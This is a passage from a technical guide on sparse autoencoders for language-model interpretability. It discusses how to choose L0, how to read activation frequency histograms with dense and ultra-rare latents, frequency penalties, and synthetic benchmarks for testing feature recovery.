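Both measures use only the decoder, so they can't show whether a latent fires on the right inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder direction can be correct while its latent almost never fires, because other latents keep displacing it from the top $k$. The measures can also miss absorption. In the worked example, absorption raises the similarity between the "animal" and "dog" directions from 0 to 0.71, but a dictionary with 32,768 latents has over 500 million pairs, so one such pair has no visible effect on the average.

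Comparing each latent's encoder and decoder directions may be more useful for finding absorption. In the example, the cosine similarity between the "animal" latent's two directions falls from 1 to 0.71. *A is for Absorption* suggests using this asymmetry as a clue, but warns that it can have other causes.

### Results on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, each on 500 million tokens. They set L0 to every multiple of 10 from 10 to 250, then to more widely spaced values up to at least 2,500. As L0 rose, the average decoder similarity fell until an elbow near 200, where the curve flattened. SAEs on Llama-3.2-1b had an elbow at a similar L0. The projection measure for Gemma was lowest at an L0 between 200 and 250.

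Sparse probing provides a check on this result that does not use the decoder. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that detects a labelled property, such as the topic of a text, from only a few latents. Across more than 100 such tasks on Gemma, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at about the same L0 of 200–250, both for probes with one latent and for probes with 16.

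Most public SAEs are much sparser. The authors checked SAEs hosted on the website Neuronpedia and found that most had an L0 below 100. If the results carry over to those models and layers, many published latents are mixtures of features. The authors suspect that this is one reason why steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations) often gives disappointing results. Turning up one such latent would turn up several features at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in text.

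The evidence that 200 is the correct L0 is weaker than the evidence that very low values cause problems. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, and real activations may contain many faint features with no clear line between present and absent. Other tests also favour different values. *A is for Absorption* measured how well single latents detect a word's first letter in published SAEs for the same model. The best scores came at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the layers and 50–100 in the second half. The best value varied by letter, so the paper warns against treating these ranges as optimal.

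The correct L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on data with 50 artificial features, the cleanest dictionaries had an L0 near 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. A narrow SAE should therefore use a lower L0 than a wide one.

JumpReLU SAEs degraded less at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs did. BatchTopK uses a single threshold for all latents, so at any setting some may fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU's separate thresholds can reduce this problem.

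A single value of $c_{\text{dec}}$ means little because the measure works by comparing SAEs trained at different L0s, and the sweep on Gemma took more than 25 runs. In some layers, such as layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the curve is nearly flat over a wide range of L0. The measure also matches probing results imperfectly, particularly at high L0. The authors therefore recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0s, especially ones that are too low, and advise using it alongside probing where labelled data exist.

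They also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training by following the slope of $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked well on artificial data. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, because the measure is noisy, responds to a change in L0 only after many steps, and is nearly flat just above the correct value. If the adjustment overshoots and L0 drops below the correct value, even temporarily, it can do lasting damage.

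The measure is more practical for a coarse sweep. Comparing it across SAEs trained at L0 values such as 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 would show whether the planned L0 lies on the steep part of the curve, where more active latents would still make the directions much cleaner. This is most useful for models of proteins or chemistry, where researchers often have no labelled concepts for a probing test.

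## Reading the activation frequency histogram: rare and dense latents

An SAE can meet its L0 target while a few latents fire on nearly every token and thousands of others hardly fire. The activation frequency histogram shows how firing is distributed across latents.

### Making the histogram

To make the histogram, run the SAE over a fixed sample of $N$ tokens and count how often each latent fires. If latent $i$ fires $c_i$ times, its place on the horizontal axis is

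$$\log_{10} f_i = \log_{10}\frac{c_i}{N}$$

On a log10 axis, a latent at −2 fires on one token in 100, and a latent at −5 on one in 100,000. Frequencies in one dictionary often span several orders of magnitude, so on a linear axis nearly all the latents would fall into the bar next to zero. A latent that never fires has a frequency of zero, which has no logarithm, so plotting code often adds a tiny constant to every frequency. This puts all such latents in one spike at the far left, at a position that depends only on the constant.

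The lowest nonzero frequency in a sample of $N$ tokens is $1/N$, so a $\log_{10}$ histogram ends at −5 for 100,000 tokens and at −6 for a million. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) used 100 million tokens for its own SAEs, which moves the edge to −8.

The histogram's shape is unreliable near its left edge. A latent with a true frequency of one in 100,000 fires about 10 times in a million tokens, give or take 3. Because counts are whole numbers, latents with one, two or three firings appear at −6, −5.7 and −5.5 on the log10 axis, with gaps that can make them look like separate groups. Measuring a latent's frequency to within roughly 10% takes about 100 firings, which a million tokens provide only for latents to the right of −4.

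### Two histograms with the same L0

The latents' activation frequencies add up to L0, so for a given number of latents, L0 fixes the average frequency but not the shape of the histogram. For example, two SAEs with 1,000 latents each and an L0 of 10 both have an average frequency of 1%, but in one, every latent could fire on about 1% of tokens, while the other could have a few dense latents and many rare ones.

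| Group | Latents | Frequency of each | Place on the axis | Contribution to L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A, all latents | 1,000 | 1% | −2 | 10 |
| SAE B, dense | 10 | 50% | −0.3 | 5 |
| SAE B, ordinary | 490 | 1% | −2 | 4.9 |
| SAE B, rare | 500 | 0.02% | −3.7 | 0.1 |

SAE A's histogram has a single bar and SAE B's has three. On a typical token, half of SAE B's active latents come from the same group of ten dense latents. Those ten are barely visible in the histogram because it counts each latent once, however often it fires. It helps to draw a second histogram that weights each latent by its frequency. Its bars add up to L0, and the ten dense latents make up half of the total.

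The June 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, compares a Gated SAE with an L0 of 37 to a standard L1 SAE with an L0 of 38. The Gated SAE had 4,998 latents that fired on more than one token in 1,000, while the standard SAE had only 360. Of those, 13 fired on more than 1% of tokens. Even if the 13 fired on every token and the others on almost 1%, they would supply only about 16 of the 38 latents active on an average token. More than half of the standard SAE's L0 must therefore have come from latents that fire on no more than one token in 1,000.

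### The usual shapes

Most latents normally form one broad hump. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 32, the average frequency is at −2.7 on the axis, but the hump usually peaks further left because a few frequent latents raise the average.

The histogram should have some spread, since some properties of text are much more common than others. In *SynthSAEBench*, the features' base probabilities range from 40% down to 0.05%. An SAE that recovered the most common feature perfectly would have a latent that fires far more than 10% of the time, the usual threshold for calling a latent dense. According to the blog post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, Matryoshka SAEs should be much better at finding frequent, general concepts such as parts of speech, which absorption breaks up in standard SAEs. More latents on the right of a Matryoshka SAE's histogram may therefore be an improvement.

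A spike at the right edge, where the log frequency is 0, consists of latents that fire on every token. Uncentred activations are a common cause. A latent that is always on with nearly the same value adds a constant vector, which the decoder bias could supply instead. Sun and colleagues studied public SAEs and found a group of very frequent latents whose decoder directions were closely aligned with the decoder bias.

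The histogram also moves during training. In an L1 run, it shifts left as the penalty warms up and L0 falls. In a TopK run, the average frequency is fixed, so if some latents drift right, others must drift left. The number of dense latents should settle early. In Sun and colleagues' TopK runs, it levelled off within about 100,000 steps and then stayed stable.

### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

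The main worry in early SAE work was a second hump at very low frequency. In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained L1 SAEs on a one-layer language model and found such a hump, made up of latents that fired on around one token in 10 million. Almost none of these latents were interpretable, while almost all the more frequent ones were. In very wide SAEs, most latents were in the low-frequency hump.

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) repeated Anthropic's work on another one-layer model and found that about 60% of the 16,384 latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. None were dead, so counting dead latents would not have revealed a problem. Removing the rare latents reduced loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

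The rare latents had nearly identical encoder directions. For 97.5% of them, the encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average direction. On one token, 95% of them fired together, or about 9,300 latents. Such an event is too rare to noticeably change average L0, but it would show up in a log of the highest number of latents active on any token.

But the decoder directions had almost nothing in common. Nanda also trained a second SAE from a different random seed, and its rare latents had almost the same encoder direction as the first SAE's (cosine similarity 0.96). This suggested that the direction came from the language model, but Nanda could not work out what it represented. When he forced the SAE's weights to be perpendicular to it, a new rare cluster formed around a different direction.

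One reader of the post suggested that these latents were dying but not yet dead. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so it dies more slowly as it fires less often. If a latent is useless, training pushes its encoder towards whichever direction keeps it silent on the most inputs. All useless latents would then converge on the same direction, which would have no meaning in terms of text. If that direction were forbidden, they would converge on the next best one.

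If this explanation is right, the latents should keep getting rarer. Nanda instead saw the cluster become more frequent late in training, drifting from below one firing in 100,000 tokens to between one in 30,000 and one in 10,000 from about 1.6 billion tokens onwards. However, his code reset every latent below one in 100,000 at regular intervals, and a bug allowed the lengths of the decoder directions to change, so the run did not test the explanation in isolation.

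The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* identified the shared direction. The rare latents have almost all their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary latents have similar weights on those neurons but also large weights on other neurons.

Those neurons are useful for silencing a latent because the SAE subtracts its decoder bias before encoding. Suppose a neuron is close to 0 on every token and the SAE subtracts 0.1. The encoder then receives about −0.1, and a weight of 5 on that neuron lowers the latent's pre-activation by about 0.5 on every token, like a second negative bias. In Anthropic's account, the L1 penalty suppresses these latents before their decoder directions become useful, and each time one fires, the gradient strengthens the silencing weights and shrinks the others. This account agrees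 with the reader's idea and also explains why the decoder directions look random.

If this account is right, the cluster should shrink in SAEs trained without an L1 penalty, and the available cases fit. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents had a smooth histogram with no large group near zero. But L1 may not be the only factor. When Nanda applied his old settings to the MLP output of a two-layer model, he got dead latents but few ultra-rare ones. The cluster is still worth looking for in any run with an L1 penalty. Barely active latents can also appear in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at a low L0.

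### Dense latents in newer SAEs

As SAEs moved away from L1, the main problem shifted from rare latents to dense ones. In early 2024, Anthropic tried a tanh penalty, which avoids shrinkage because it levels off for strongly active latents. The new SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to a large number of high-frequency latents, some of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. Raising the penalty did not remove them, and the team stopped pursuing the method.

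A few months later, TopK and Gated SAEs showed a similar pattern. In Anthropic's comparison, a TopK SAE with an L0 of 50 had 261 latents with activation frequencies above 1%, and one with an L0 of 20 had 54, compared with 13 for the standard SAE at an L0 of 38. Another TopK run, with an L0 of 100, had dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and were largely uninterpretable. At an L0 of 20, the densest latents seemed acceptable, so the researchers recommended a lower L0 and thought they might have judged the tanh penalty too harshly.

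That advice conflicts with the previous section's evidence that latents mix features when L0 is too low. Lowering L0 until the dense latents disappear could cause this mixing, which is harder to see than dense latents.

### Penalising high frequency

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more direct remedy in 2025. An L0 penalty depends only on the average frequency, so it allows any number of dense latents as long as others fire less to compensate. They kept the L0 term for JumpReLU SAEs and added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. Up to constant factors, such a penalty is

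$$\sum_i \left( f_i + \frac{f_i^2}{f_0} \right)$$

where $f_0$ is the frequency at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With $f_0$ = 0.1, SAE A from the earlier example has a penalty of 11 and SAE B has one of about 35.5, although an L0 penalty would treat them alike. The ten dense latents account for 30 of the 35.5. Rare latents are almost unaffected, because the square of a small frequency is tiny.

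The team trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most latents that activated on more than about 10% of tokens and left the rest of the histogram nearly unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty at the same L0, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

To find out whether the latents had become easier to interpret, the researchers had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. A latent's score $s_i$ is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual values. They then averaged the scores in two ways, once with equal weights and once with each latent weighted by its frequency:

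$$\bar{s}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Suppose SAE B's ten dense latents score 0.1 and all the others score 0.8. The equal-weight average is 0.79, which makes nearly all the latents look interpretable. The frequency-weighted average is 0.45, which better describes what a person would find when looking up the latents active on a random token.

The equal-weight averages showed no clear pattern. The frequency-weighted scores tended to be better with the new penalty than with the standard one, although Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0. Above a certain L0, the new SAEs became more interpretable as L0 rose, which Smith and colleagues could not explain.

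The researchers were also unsure whether to remove dense latents. The penalty might split one uninterpretable dense latent into several rarer latents that are no easier to interpret. In the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post about the penalty, a reader argued that dense latents may be the axes of a multidimensional feature present on most tokens. Splitting them could then improve the SAE's interpretability scores while making it represent the network's features less accurately. The researchers agreed this was plausible. One replied that an improvised training method is fine if the evaluation measures the right thing, but the reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do.

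Google adopted the idea anyway in its large public collection of SAEs and related models for Gemma 3, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*. The main penalty holds L0 near a target, and a secondary one acts on high-frequency latents. An aggressive version of the secondary penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that all the models in the collection were trained with a frequency penalty. Their histograms therefore provide no evidence about whether Gemma 3 has dense features, since training would have removed dense latents either way.

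### Evidence that dense latents reflect the network

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents, defined as those with an activation frequency above 10%, are an artifact of training. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

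The SAE trained on activations without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control still had many, at both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If dense latents were an accident of training, new ones should have appeared in the remaining directions, so they evidently come from a particular part of the activations. The test doesn't show that the network uses that part, because any direction along which the activations vary on nearly every token would probably lead to dense latents, whether or not later layers depend on it.

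Most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, two latents with opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with a score for each latent:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $d_i$ its decoder direction. If another latent points the opposite way in both, each cosine is close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Near-duplicates would score high too, but the researchers found none. Among latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens, most scored above 0.9.

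The pairs exist because latent values cannot be negative. Suppose a quantity stored along direction $d$ is positive on about half of all tokens and negative on the rest. If the quantity is −2, a latent with direction $d$ cannot represent it, but a latent with direction $-d$ can fire at 2. Each latent is active on about half of all tokens. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative latent values. The number of dense latents can therefore be about twice the number of dense directions.

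Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope, Google's earlier SAEs for Gemma 2, into six classes with automated tests.

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the expected way |
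| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | More than 20% of the encoder weight lies in the 10 output directions with the least effect |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | This property predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
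| Principal component | The direction with the most variance | Cosine similarity with it above 0.75 |

Layer 25 had 21 dense alphabet latents, 20% of its dense latents. That implies about 105 dense latents in total, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each dense latent fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so an average of at least 10 are active per token.

The evidence is much better for some classes than for others. The nullspace latents look meaningless from the text they fire on, but removing some of them from the activations changed how spread out the model's predictions were. This effect shrank when the researchers froze the scale of the model's final normalisation step, which suggests that the network uses these directions to regulate its confidence.

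It is less clear what the context-binding latents represent. The researchers steered the model towards one latent of a pair and asked another language model which latent's passages the new text resembled. The second model was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same document, and in 53–80% when they came from other documents. These latents may track whatever topic is current, or they may represent something general that nobody has been able to describe.

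Together, the six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Anthropic researchers also found many dense latents to be interpretable, though they had long assumed these were noise. The April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes the ten densest units in a cross-layer transcoder, a related kind of decomposition, with 30 million units. Six had plausible interpretations, such as newlines, commas and possible ends of sentences. With so many units available, training could easily have split these ten into rarer ones. It did not, which the researchers took as a hint that all ten have a role. Unlike the dense latents in SAEs, these units did not form antipodal pairs.

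Other results favour the sceptics. McDougall and colleagues found that more frequently active latents were slightly less interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts protein structure and reports that almost no latent in the high-frequency band had a crisp interpretation.

Both sides can be right if the dense subspace is real but the individual latents are a poor choice of axes for it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by Sun and others, found that SAEs with different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Delisle and Tan explain how this can happen for the first principal component. A TopK SAE can reconstruct it equally well with one latent that points along it or with several that point partly along it and whose other components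 cancel. For example, one latent along (1, 0) produces the vector (2, 0) with an activation of 2, while two latents along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) need activations of 1.41 each, or 2.83 in total. The TopK loss does not favour the single latent, but a small L1 penalty does because it penalises total activation, and adding one made latents from different runs more alike.

On this evidence, dense latents are worth keeping by default and interpreting as a group. A frequency penalty makes more sense when people need to read the active latents token by token and can accept that the information in dense latents may be spread over many rarer ones.

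### What a normal histogram can hide

Frequency does not depend on which tokens a latent fires on. A latent that fires on French legal text and one that fires on an arbitrary mixture of commas, surnames and chemical formulas fall into the same bar if each is active on one token in 1,000.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) compares an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with one whose training also penalised latents that a second SAE could break down further. Both had an L0 of 64 and similar frequency distributions. Yet the penalised SAE's latents fired together less often, even after adjusting for their frequencies, and had better interpretability scores, differences that could not have been predicted from the two histograms.

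Frequency carries a little information about quality. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents that failed to reappear under another training seed fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that did. These averages are only 0.4 apart on the histogram's log10 axis, so both groups can easily fall within the same hump.

A smooth histogram with no dead latents shows only that the dictionary is in use, so it doesn't prove that the SAE is good. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* takes its histogram, which has both properties, as a sign of "stable and well-utilized" features. The paper also notes that the average frequency matches 32/4,096, which TopK guarantees.

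### What to do about an abnormal histogram

1. **Repeat the measurement on more text.** Use enough tokens for the latents in question to fire about 100 times each, taken from many documents. If a low hump spreads out or moves with the sample size, it was at least partly a counting effect.

2. **Compare like with like.** Draw the histogram for earlier checkpoints on the same tokens, and for another SAE of the same type, width and L0 at the same layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the number of dense latents rises in the last two layers, so a comparison across layers can mislead.

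3. **For a hump of rare latents, inspect the encoder.** Compute each rare latent's cosine similarity with the group's average encoder direction, and find the highest number of active latents on any token. Then take the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions. In Anthropic's 2023 SAE, this was close to 1 for healthy latents and scattered around 0 for the rare cluster. Finally, delete the group and measure the loss again. If the encoder directions nearly coincide and the loss hardly changes, the latents are wasted.

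4. **For dense latents, start with the simple explanations.** List everything above 10% and match up the antipodal pairs. Compare the decoder directions with the decoder bias, the mean activation and the first principal component. Then test for position in the text, part of speech and the first letter of the next token. Read examples only after that, because some dense latents have a clear function but no visible pattern in the text.

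5. **Measure how much the dense group matters.** Remove the whole group and record the rise in cross-entropy. Then do the same with a set of ordinary latents that contributes equally to L0. Removing one latent of a pair at a time could understate the effect, since the other still carries half of the signal.

6. **Retrain only for a cause that retraining can fix.** If latents are always on because of the mean, centre the activations. If a large share of the dictionary is in a useless rare cluster, reduce the L1 penalty, warm it up more slowly or switch to a type of SAE without one. If dozens of dense latents remain unexplained at a high L0, train one SAE at a lower L0 and another with a frequency penalty, and check both for mixed features before choosing. A few dense latents with known functions are no reason to retrain.

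## Testing the indicators where the right answer is known

Because the experimenter chooses the features in artificial activations, they can check a run's statistics against what the SAE learned. The toy models in the section on L0 used 5 to 50 features. Larger tests show what the dashboard looks like when an SAE fails on hundreds or thousands of features.

### How to build the test

The recipe is much the same in every study:

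1. Choose the feature directions, usually random vectors of length 1, with more features than dimensions.
2. For each sample, draw which features are present, using a set probability for each.
3. Give each of these features a strength, multiply its direction by the strength, and add up the results.
4. Train an SAE on these sums alone.
5. Compare the decoder directions with the true directions, and the latents' firings with the true firings.

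The usual recovery score for a feature $f_i$ is its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction:

$$R_i = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

Even a dictionary of random directions scores well above zero on this measure. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with a given feature. A feature should therefore count as recovered only above a high threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.95.

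Several features can also share one latent under this score. *SynthSAEBench* and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) avoid this by pairing each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity. The average similarity over these pairs is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Some papers use "MCC" for the correlation between latent values and feature strengths, which also depends on the encoder.

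A latent can have the correct direction and still fire incorrectly, so a full test also needs to measure precision (the share of the latent's firings on which its feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires).

### Good reconstruction with almost no true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. The features occurred independently, averaging 20 per sample. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their width and sparsity matched the data.

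In the simpler version, every feature occurred on 0.625% of samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so the directions were learnable. The authors suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents in every sample allows fewer alternative solutions.

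Geometry helps to explain how the other three could score 67%. Take a dictionary of 3,200 random directions and let the 20 best aligned with each activation fire. Their average cosine similarity with the activation, $\bar{c}$, is about 0.28. The parts of these directions that point away from the activation are unrelated to each other and partly cancel in the sum. With the best overall scale, the share of variance explained is

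$$\text{EV} \approx \frac{k\,\bar{c}^2}{k\,\bar{c}^2 + 1 - \bar{c}^2}$$

For $k = 20$ this gives about 63%, so an explained variance of 67% is only slightly better than what random directions can achieve.

### Why rare features hardly affect the loss

In the more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

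The bias towards frequent features follows from the variance each one contributes. A feature that occurs with probability $p_i$ and strength $c$ has variance

$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c^2] - p_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[c]^2 \approx p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]$$

because $p_i$ is at most 0.063 here and its square is tiny. All features have the same distribution of strengths, so a feature's share of the variance is roughly proportional to its frequency.

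The exponent $u = \log_{10} p_i$ is evenly distributed between −5.5 and −1.2, a range of 4.3. The most frequent fraction $q$ of the features occupies the top $4.3q$ of that range, so its share of the variance is

$$\frac{\int_{-1.2-4.3q}^{-1.2} 10^u\,du}{\int_{-5.5}^{-1.2} 10^u\,du} \approx 1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

| Most frequent features | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 7% | 50% |
| 9% | 59% |
| 20% | 86% |
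| 43% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 99.3% |

The rarest 1,600 features, half of the total, account for only 0.7% of the variance, so learning all of them perfectly would raise an SAE's explained variance by less than one percentage point.

Variance shares are only part of the explanation. TopK's explained variance was about the same as the other SAEs', but it should have been far higher if each SAE reconstructed only the features it had recovered. The other SAEs must have reconstructed much of the remaining variance with latents that matched no single feature, as in the equal-frequency test.

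Sparse autoencoders also learn rare features late. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent learns a feature's direction more slowly the less often the feature is active. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the most frequent feature occurs about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Rescaling the updates to cancel this slowdown improved the detection of rare features in Vafaii and colleagues' artificial data.

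A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has finished learning rare features, since they could still be improving without visibly affecting the loss. Tests that give every feature the same probability, such as the 16 configurations in *Beyond SAEs*, cannot reveal this problem.

### Near-perfect reconstruction with too many active latents

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found an even larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of 4 to 8 present per sample. Some features could occur only together with a "parent" feature, which should encourage absorption. Plascencia trained plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, using 20 runs at each of ten settings.

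None of the 200 runs recovered all 256 features, a strict standard that required each feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Few individual features met that threshold either, with only 215 matches out of a possible 51,200 across all runs (0.42%). A typical feature's best cosine similarity was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.34 for random directions.

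| Indicator | Reading across the ten settings |
|---|---|
| Explained variance, estimated from the reported errors | Above 99.8% |
| Loss near the end of training | Almost flat, with a median change of 0.07% over the last 4,000 updates |
| Share of latents active per sample | 23–48% |
| L0, from that share and the number of latents | About 75–123 |
| Features with their own latent | 0–3.6% |

Even without knowing the true L0, a researcher should have been able to tell that the measured L0 was too high. Any activation in 64 dimensions can be written exactly as a combination of at most 64 directions, so an SAE that uses 75 or more is hardly giving a sparse description. The explained variance would have looked excellent, but that is easy to achieve with so many active latents.

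Another warning sign was that raising the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ from 0.0003 to 0.01 increased L0 from about 75 to 122 in SAEs with 256 latents. A stronger penalty normally lowers L0. The latent values also shrank, so the penalty was making latents fire more weakly rather than less often.

Some of these firings may be negligibly small. Plascencia counted a latent as active if its value exceeded $10^{-8}$, while the true strengths were between 1 and 2. An ordinary L0 counter, which counts every value above zero, would have given about the same result. Recomputing L0 with a threshold of, say, 1% of a typical latent value helps in a run like this. If the count drops to a plausible level, the SAE is sparser than it seemed, though its directions are still wrong.

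The penalties were also weak. With this loss, even the largest $\lambda$ would reduce a lone latent's value by only 0.01. Someone tuning a real run would probably have tried stronger penalties or another type of SAE. The experiment is good evidence against relying on reconstruction alone, but it does not show that an SAE can fail while every indicator looks healthy. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs are a better example of such a failure, because their L0 was exactly right.

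Doubling the number of updates at the setting with the best-aligned latents raised the median cosine similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs with ordinary small batches, covering many more settings, and again found no full recovery. A third of those SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features, but the other 2,200 had enough.

### SynthSAEBench: a larger and more realistic test

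The two experiments above use small activation spaces and simple relationships between features. In *SynthSAEBench*, with its 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, an average of 34 features are active per sample. To generate a sample, the code:

1. draws a normally distributed number for every feature, with weak correlations between features;
2. marks a feature as present if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features;
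3. removes features whose parent is absent, and keeps at most one of any group of siblings;
4. draws a strength for each remaining feature and scales it by the strength of its parent;
5. adds up the directions times their strengths, plus a constant vector.

The hierarchy has 128 trees that together contain 10,880 of the features. For example, an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.

The standard test trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. With so few latents, at least three quarters of the features can't have one of their own. The designers chose this number because they assume that real networks have more features than any SAE has latents.

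Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly but had the best MCC and the best F1 score, which peaked at about 0.88. If precision and recall were equal, a latent with that score would miss about one in eight of its feature's occurrences, and about one in eight of its firings would be false. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations well but had poor MCC and F1 scores, so choosing between these two types by reconstruction would have favored the one that matched the true features less well.

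Logistic-regression probes trained on the true labels, one for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, had an average F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features much better than any of the SAEs did.

Matching Pursuit adds one latent at a time, and geometry explains why it reconstructs activations well. With 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best one has a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with what remains of the activation, so each step removes about 5% of the remaining squared length. After 25 steps, roughly 70% of the total is gone. In 1,536 dimensions, the same 25 steps remove only about 20%. More overlap between directions therefore makes it easier to reconstruct activations with the wrong latents.

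The benchmark showed the same effect in trained SAEs. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs rose while their F1 and MCC fell. For the other SAE types, explained variance fell along with F1 and MCC.

Other changes to the data also moved the scores in different directions. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for every type except Matryoshka but slightly lowered F1. More variation in firing strength improved MCC but lowered F1, because strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak firings are hard to tell from interference.

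Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on the benchmark. They measured recovery as the mean highest cosine similarity between true and learned directions.

| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
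| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues take these numbers as confirmation that high explained variance can accompany low recovery. For example, BatchTopK at an L0 of 100 and TopK at an L0 of 20 have nearly the same explained variance, but their recovery scores are 0.489 and 0.644. At a fixed L0, though, ranking the SAEs by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery, so choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction would have worked in this table.

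Matryoshka SAEs come last here, although they came first in the benchmark's own results. Differences in training may be responsible, since the benchmark's Matryoshka SAEs used the special auxiliary loss described earlier. The two papers also used different measures of recovery. Until someone reruns both experiments with the same code, the safest reading is that explained variance only sometimes tracks recovery, and that you can't tell from the dashboard when it does.

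All four types recovered more at an L0 of 100 than at 20, even though 20 is closer to the true value of 34. This fits the earlier evidence that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high.

### Telling a bad dictionary from a bad encoder

A low recovery score can mean that the decoder directions are wrong or that the right latents fire at the wrong times. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separate the two. They trained SAEs on artificial data and tested them on combinations of features that never occurred together in training. Four checks locate the error:

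| Check | What a bad result points to |
|---|---|
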